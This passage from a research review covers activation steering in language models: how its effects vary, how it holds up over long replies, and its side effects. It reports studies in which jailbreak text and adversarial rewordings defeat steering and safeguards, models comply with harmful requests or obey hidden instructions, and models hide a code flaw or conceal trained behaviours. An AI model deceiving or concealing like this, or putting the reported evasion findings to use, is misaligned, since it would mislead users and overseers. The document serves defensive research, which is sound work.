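Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. To measure how far a steered output strays from this curve, they used the Bhattacharyya distance,

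−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

where p is the steered distribution and q is the nearest distribution on the curve. The distance is zero when the two are identical. The table gives the sum over the 50 steps, averaged over pairs of answers.

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The reverse test also succeeded, though less clearly. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the output change in the natural order, and the resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did. The fit (R²) was between 0.75 and 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, it was 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

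The same contrast appeared when the model had to learn a new arrangement of words, a grid or a cylinder, from a long random walk in the prompt, and in a small video model that predicts the position of a car on a hill. Straight-line steering blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly up the hill.

The two steering methods differed in more than the shape of the path. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 dimensions in which the researchers had fitted it and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Straight-line steering replaced the whole activation, so some of the unnatural output may come from discarding information about the prompt. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 dimensions would separate this effect from that of the path's shape. Ordinary steering differs from both methods because it adds a vector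 to the prompt's activation without replacing any of it.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a model whose predictions should follow a distribution with a given mean and spread. Steering in a straight line towards a different mean gave predictions that matched none of the intended distributions well, while steering along the curve kept the predictions much closer to them.

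These experiments are evidence against the rule that doubling the steering strength doubles the change in output, but they also show that the position on the curve predicts the output quite well. So far, this finding covers next-token probabilities for concepts with a clear order or layout. Nobody knows whether refusal or sycophancy has a comparable curve, and Wurgaft and colleagues list such concepts as future work. Their method also relies mostly on knowing the order of the answers in advance. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) tries to remove this requirement by learning the surface from data.

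### Steering compared with the model's own activations

Even when steering produces the intended answer, the model may have reached it in an unusual way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) distinguishes changing an answer from changing the information the model goes on to use. Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 4 and the next instruction is to add 3. An edit that changes the stored total to 6 should lead to 9, or to 12 if the instruction is instead to double the total. Steering that only makes the token "9" more likely would give 9 in both cases.

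They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on a task of this kind, in which part of the state depends on the order of earlier moves. Editing that part inside the activation, without changing the written text, made a Qwen model continue from the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Random edits did so in about 2% of cases. When they changed the next move, the next state changed accordingly.

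A function vector for the first version produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, so its outputs seemed similar to those of the successful edit. At most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the edit used, so these similar outputs came from largely different changes to the activation.

Shih and colleagues then compared function vectors with natural activations on two ordinary tasks, forming past tenses in Qwen2.5-7B and translating from English to Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt had ten worked examples, with the answers either correct or shuffled among the examples. The researchers tried to restore the right answer on the shuffled prompts by changing the activation at the last token.

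The table shows how much the right answer's log-probability rises relative to a wrong answer's. A score of 1 equals the rise from inserting the correct prompt's activations after every remaining layer. That insertion produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts.

| Change at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
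| Function vector, shortened to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural difference, lengthened to match the function vector | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural difference is the gap between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. At their usual strength, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of the natural difference, they did almost nothing, and so did the activation from the correct prompt. So in these two cases, steering didn't work by recreating the state the model normally reaches at that layer.

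A changed answer shows that later computation responds to the steering vector, but not that the vector encodes the task in the form the model normally uses, or that later layers will treat it that way when the context changes. Two further tests by Shih and colleagues support this caution. When they subtracted the vector again at a later layer, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted it late in the network. When they told the model to answer using reassigned labels, the steering effect didn't follow the new assignment.

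An important weakness of the comparison is that the function vectors come from attention heads well after the layers where the researchers added them. At those earlier layers, the model may not yet have gathered the task information at the last token. In that case, inserting the natural activation there would fail even if the vector resembled a state that arises later. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the natural state could arise at other layers or positions. They also tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

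The Qwen results pose the biggest problem for forecasting, because another task's vector raised the right answer at least as much as the intended one did. The examples used to build a vector therefore don't reliably predict its effect at that strength. But the effect still appeared on average across 64 new prompts, so a vector that works through an unnatural mechanism can still have a regular effect.

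### How one token changes the rest of a reply

The third claim concerns generation. Suppose someone asks a steered model whether to move to Lisbon. At a strength of 1.00, the two highest logits for the first token are 5.01 for "It" and 5.00 for "Yes". Each unit of strength adds 2 to the logit of "Yes" and leaves "It" unchanged. At a strength of 1.01, "Yes" has a logit of 5.02 and wins. With greedy decoding, the replies might be:

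- At 1.00: "It depends on whether you can keep your job."
- At 1.01: "Yes, and spring is a good time to look for a flat."

If these are the only likely tokens, the probability of "Yes" has risen from 49.75% to 50.25%. Greedy decoding turns this half-point change into a different reply. From the second token on, the model's input differs between the two runs, so the outputs would keep differing even without further steering.

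A slight change in steering strength has more chances to alter a long reply than a short one. If the change alters the chosen token 1% of the time at each step, the probability that the two replies are still identical after n tokens is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 tokens and 13% after 200.

Rounding errors alone can change a model's output, even under greedy decoding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the number and type of GPUs and the batch size. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the same problem in hosted models. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and gave 80 different replies, which were identical until the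 103rd token. When the software performed the arithmetic in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies matched. Fixing the order of arithmetic can therefore remove this source of variation, but not the model's sensitivity to other small changes.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked a model's internal states after a small disturbance. While the disturbed and undisturbed runs chose the same tokens, the difference between their states could shrink. Once they chose different tokens, it grew quickly. This growth comes in jumps, so it is hard to summarise as a single rate. If the rate were a constant Λ per token, a small error δ would grow to about δe^(ΛK) after K tokens. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), nobody has measured this rate for language models.

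Two replies can have hardly a sentence in common and both be sycophantic. If the researcher adds the vector at every token, it keeps pushing both replies in the same direction. With random sampling, the vector in the Lisbon example would also raise the share of replies that begin with "Yes" by only half a percentage point. Compounding is therefore strong evidence that the exact text can't be forecast, but much weaker evidence that the frequency of a behaviour can't be.

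### The forecasters' reply

Researchers who forecast steering outcomes can accept each of these claims and still address it. They can include the prompt among their predictors, which in principle accounts for input dependence. They can train on steered activations, as Fan and colleagues did, so the states don't have to resemble natural ones. They can also wait until the first few tokens have been generated, when some of the early choices are already fixed.

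They also predict outcomes coarser than the output text, such as the dataset-level steerability that Braun linked to separation. This is an average, so errors on single inputs can partly cancel.

This reply is convincing for average effects but less so for individual outputs, where Fan and colleagues' predictor still made many mistakes on new concepts. It is unclear from those mistakes whether the information the predictor needed was unavailable or the predictor failed to use it.

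### How to measure the irreducible error

Researchers could estimate how much prediction error comes from random sampling by generating many replies with the same prompt, vector, location and strength, changing only the random choice of tokens. Suppose that in one setting 35 of 50 replies succeed, ten are under-steered and five are over-steered. A forecast made before generation can be right at most 70% of the time, by always predicting success. If 48 of 50 replies are over-steered in a second setting, the limit there is 96%, and the average across the two is 83%. A predictor with an average accuracy of 72% could therefore improve by at most 11 points, and the remaining 17 points of error would be due to random sampling. With only 50 replies per setting, these limits would be approximate.

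Ong and colleagues repeated their measurements and showed that noise explains little of the error in their side-effect forecasts. This result leaves open whether a steering vector determines the output, because it concerns average scores, and single replies may be much noisier.

Greedy decoding needs a different test, because repeating a run exactly gives the same reply every time. Researchers could change the steering strength by 1% or paraphrase the prompt, then count how often the judged outcome changes. If the wording changed often but the outcome rarely did, the compounding of small differences would do little to limit forecasts of behaviour.

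Researchers could also stop a steered reply after two, six, 20 and 50 tokens and generate many continuations from each point. If nearly all the continuations from the sixth token had the same outcome, a good predictor could forecast it at that point. If the outcomes stayed mixed until the 50th, the randomness in sampling later tokens would limit the accuracy of any predictor that used only the first six.

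Researchers could test whether unnatural activations make steered outputs harder to predict by measuring how far each steered activation lies from a large collection of natural ones and checking whether prediction error increases with that distance. They would have to compare cases with similar steering strengths, since stronger steering usually moves the activation further and also makes incoherent text more likely. If predictions were no worse for the most distant activations, unnatural activations would not explain the remaining error.

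## What this means for reliable control of generation

A developer can steer a deployed model without predicting its exact wording, but the steering vector must work on requests that nobody tested, keep working in long replies, and leave the model's other abilities and safeguards intact. An average effect on inputs like the training examples is weak evidence that the vector will do any of these.

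### Misspelled and reworded inputs

In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) tested whether steering still works after small changes in wording. They steered five Llama and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, on yes/no questions about six traits. Three programs then searched for synonyms or misspellings that kept a question's meaning similar but lowered the probability of the target answer. The search stopped once that probability fell below 30%.

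In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, steering with a difference-in-means vector gave the target answer an average probability of 87% on questions about conscientiousness. Rewording the questions lowered it to 21%. This drop overstates the failure of steering, because the unsteered model already gave the target answer a probability of 81% on the original questions. Some of the drop may come from rewordings that changed the model's own answer.

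A better measure compares the steered and unsteered models on the same reworded question. By that measure, steering moved the model in the intended direction on 90% of the original conscientiousness questions but only 41% of the reworded ones. For a trait about self-improvement, the share fell from 81% to 33%. The programs searched for the most damaging wording, so these figures show what an attacker could achieve. Ordinary typos should do less harm, though the experiment can't show how much less.

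Rewording the training questions also changed which layer *LayerNavigator* selected. For difference-in-means vectors, the average shift ranged from 0.7 to 6.7 layers, depending on the model and trait. Rebuilding the vectors from reworded examples restored part of the lost effect in the larger models, mostly without weakening steering on the original questions. But *LayerNavigator* often did not select the best layer for the rebuilt vectors, which is a reason to test any predicted layer by steering at it.

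Prompt format also affects steering. In *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), encoding requests in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, weakened steering more consistently than the other changes did. Changing the role or template in the prompt weakened steering in some settings and strengthened it in others.

### Long replies and conversations

Over a long reply, the effect of steering could fade, or it could build up as later tokens attend to more and more steered ones.

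Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Steering controlled topic, sentiment and readability, but strengths above 2 damaged the text. The models first invented facts that matched the steering vector, such as happy events that weren't in the source, and then repeated words associated with it. A check for fluency alone could miss the invented facts. The longest summaries had only 300 tokens, so these results may not apply to much longer replies.

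*VERS* (2026) covers longer text, adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in each reasoning answer to reduce expressions of doubt. Steering removed 99% to 100% of the detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph, and repetition fell over the course of the answer. A random vector of the same length changed little.

Steering has been less reliable in conversations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports tests on 20-turn conversations with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen and five concepts. With CAA, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model got stuck in repetition loops. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91% to 71%, and with the paper's own steering method, from 93% to 80%. The researchers tuned the steering methods on the first turn only, so weaker steering might have stayed effective for longer.

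Steering every token equally also caused heavy repetition over several turns in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026). Steering only the tokens that fell short of a threshold caused much less. *VERS* may therefore have avoided the problem because it steers fewer tokens, only those at paragraph breaks.

### Side effects on safeguards

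Steering can achieve its intended effect and still weaken a related safeguard. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four chat models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife. They included refused harmful requests in the training examples so that the models would keep refusing such requests. They then tested the models on harmful requests with and without jailbreak text (wording designed to bypass safeguards).

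The table shows difference-in-means results before and after steering. The safety score is 1 minus a harmfulness score from a classifier.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
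| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell with all five steering methods in all four models. General knowledge and maths scores changed significantly for only one method in one model, so a developer who checked only those scores and harmful requests without jailbreaks could easily have missed the drop in safety.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that this happened because the Qwen model's activations for jailbroken requests lay close to those for harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer one group also affects the other. They tested only steering methods, but a prompt or fine-tuning that made the models equally compliant might weaken the same safeguard.

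The name of a behaviour is a poor guide to how steering towards it will affect jailbreaks. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering towards sycophancy generally made jailbreaks more successful, while steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) is the usual starting point for comparing steering with its alternatives. It covers 500 concepts and gives each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any score is zero, the overall score is zero. Herbster and colleagues cite AxBench as evidence that prompting and fine-tuning outperform steering.

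The newest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), covers more side effects. It compares 23 methods in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The next table gives some results for the smaller model, relative to no steering. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The last column shows how much of the overall gain in English remained in four other languages.

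| Method | Concept gain | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| Push that varies by token, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Heyman and Vandeputte's method, the varying push, expressed the concept most strongly and beat the prompt on AxBench's overall score. But Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects, including changes in knowledge, maths, bias and resistance to jailbreaks, and found that in both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also did more damage.

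The comparison may be unfair to difference-in-means, because Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 whenever a method used a single layer. In the smaller model, Tan and colleagues had found layer 14 best for many datasets. The concepts differ, so layer 14 might not be better here, but without a sweep it is hard to say how much of the poor result comes from the choice of layer. One clear advantage of difference-in-means was that it kept much of its effect with only a few training examples.

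Steering compares better with prompting when the aim is to change the general character of a text. In experiments by Braun and colleagues, summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Llama had an average sentiment score of −0.08 under a neutral prompt and 0.27 under an encouraging one. When steering was added to the neutral prompt, the score was 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models, prompting was about as effective as steering and did almost no damage to the text.

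Combining prompting with steering worked best. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, an encouraging prompt with a steering strength of 0.5 changed sentiment about as much as steering alone at 1.5. For complex instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompting still worked better than their own method.

### Steering reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and they may settle on a behaviour only partway through. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied this in four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using six behaviours that included short-sighted choices, compliance with harmful requests and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. When they sampled ten replies to each prompt, 23% to 88% of the prompts produced some replies with the behaviour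 and some without it, depending on the model and behaviour. In one case, the model had a 70% chance of complying with a harmful request if its reasoning began with "Okay" and a 40% chance if it began with "Alright".

Probes were trained on the activations at the end of each sentence to predict how likely the behaviour was in the final answer. They identified the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. Probes trained only on final answers did worse, especially early in the reasoning. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the best activations for building a vector come from just before a behaviour appears.

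Future Probe Controlled Generation (FPCG) uses a probe's forecasts of the model's behaviour to control its output without changing any activation. The model writes ten candidates for the next sentence, and FPCG keeps the one that the probe rates most or least likely to lead to the behaviour. In QwQ-32B, this raised the share of short-sighted choices from 18% to 69% when promoting them and lowered it to 3% when suppressing them. It had less effect on obedience to hidden instructions, which rose from 86% to 93% or fell to 78%.

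To compare FPCG with ordinary steering, Kortukov and colleagues added difference-in-means vectors at two or three layers in each model.

| Model | Total layers | Layers tried | Layer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 15, 20, 25 | 15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 20, 32 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 20, 21 | 20 |
| QwQ-32B | 64 | 32, 50 | 32 |

Kortukov and colleagues used the earliest candidate layer in every model. In gpt-oss-20b, both candidates were in the last fifth of the network, and the steering vectors ruined almost all replies for three of the six behaviours. They count these among the cases where FPCG succeeds and activation steering fails, but steering at an earlier layer might have worked. They also built the vectors from final answers, the worst source for predicting behaviour.

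The evidence that FPCG does less damage is stronger. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods had broadly similar effects at strengths that kept most replies usable. Vectors raised perplexity in nine of 12 cases, and FPCG did so in one. In QwQ-32B, vectors usually had the larger effect. FPCG has to generate about ten times as many sentences, although choosing between only two candidates changed behaviour noticeably. It can select only from sentences the model would write anyway, so it is unlikely to produce a behaviour that the model almost never shows.

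### A procedure for choosing a setting

The following steps are for one behaviour in one model.

1. Write a good prompt for the behaviour and measure its effect. Steering has to improve on this result, either alone or combined with the prompt.
2. Build the vector from varied wordings and shortlist three layers. The index d′ is a reasonable guide, since its top three layers usually recovered nearly all the gain of a full sweep. Include a late layer if the aim is to promote particular words.
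3. Try five strengths at each of the three layers, because the best strength differs between layers.
4. Judge free text at the length, and over the number of turns, that users will see. Herbster and colleagues keep only settings with at least 90% of normal coherence, then choose the one with the strongest effect.
5. On new prompts, compare each steered reply with an unsteered one and count how many moved the wrong way. If none of 200 did, the true share is probably below 1.5%.
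6. Measure unrelated abilities, such as maths, and related safeguards, such as resistance to jailbreaks. As Ong and colleagues point out, a side effect can show up only on prompts that give the affected behaviour a chance to appear.
7. Repeat the tests after any change of model, including further training.

With 50 prompts per run, the 15 runs in step 3 require 750 replies, while a full sweep over 22 layers requires 5,500 replies from 110 runs. Step 5 adds 400 replies, half of them unsteered. If none of the three layers works, testing the other 19 takes another 95 runs, which is worth doing before concluding that the behaviour can't be steered.

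The fourth step matters because the strength with the largest effect can be a bad choice. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports tests of refusal steering at different strengths in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With one of its vectors, the model refused 85% of harmless prompts at a strength of 8, and 2% of the replies were degenerate. At 10, the refusal rate peaked at 91%, but 29% of the replies were degenerate. At 12, the refusal rate fell to 74%, and most of the text was ruined.

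Changing the task or adding a vector also requires new tests. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that vectors transferred to another task only if the trait was natural there. Combining several traits made steering less effective and less coherent, and the strength sometimes had to be retuned with each added trait.

### Results in larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Yang, Goyal, Le, Braun, Kortukov, Herbster and their co-authors tested 30 models in total, counting a model once for each study that used it, and 22 of them had fewer than 15 billion parameters.

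Results from larger models are mixed. Braun and colleagues found that larger models responded more strongly to steering and stayed coherent at strengths that ruined smaller models' text. Ali and colleagues had found that refusal steering had a smaller effect in larger Llama 2 models, but they measured answer letters instead of free text. Despite its size, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen was vulnerable to Le and Le's rewordings. But it activates only part of its network for each token, and steering had barely changed its answers even before the rewording.

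The best layer looks more stable. Herbster and colleagues found that steering Llama-3.3-70B worked best at about layer 26 of 80 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion. Earlier sweeps of the 80-layer Llama 2 found that layers 30 and 32 worked best. For this family, a developer could reasonably start the search a little over a third of the way through the network.

### Safety tool or research tool

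Herbster and colleagues make the strongest case for using steering as a safeguard. They gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to hide a mistake, such as a security flaw it had missed in a code review. Steering raised its honesty score to between 62 and 77 out of 100, depending on the method, with coherence of 87 to 89. Steering acts on the activations whatever the prompt contains, whereas an instruction to be honest would have had to compete with the malicious prompt.

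Two of their methods push only the tokens that fall below a threshold on the honesty direction. One reflects each such token across the threshold. With the threshold at 0, a token at −3 moves to 3, one at −0.2 moves to 0.2, and one at 1 stays where it is. Both methods generally preserved the model's other abilities better than a constant push did. Steering along the same honesty direction reduced deception in the game Among Us and doubled the rate at which hidden behaviours were revealed in AuditBench, a set of models that researchers had trained to conceal them.

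The case against using steering as a safeguard is that it has to withstand people who are looking for its failures. If steering blocks 95% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Average honesty scores don't measure this risk, and the searches by Le and Le suggest that an attacker could do much better than trying at random. Many of the methods in *FaithSteer-BENCH* failed even before the stress tests, because they controlled the behaviour unreliably or damaged other abilities.

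Steering is therefore easier to justify for tone and style, where an occasional failure does little harm, and for audits, where researchers can check the findings. A developer could also add it to safeguards that already work without it, after checking that it doesn't weaken them. The evidence doesn't yet support relying on steering as the only barrier to serious harm. A fairer test of that use would have attackers spend equal effort searching for prompts that defeat the steered model and prompts that defeat an unsteered model given a system prompt for the same behaviour.
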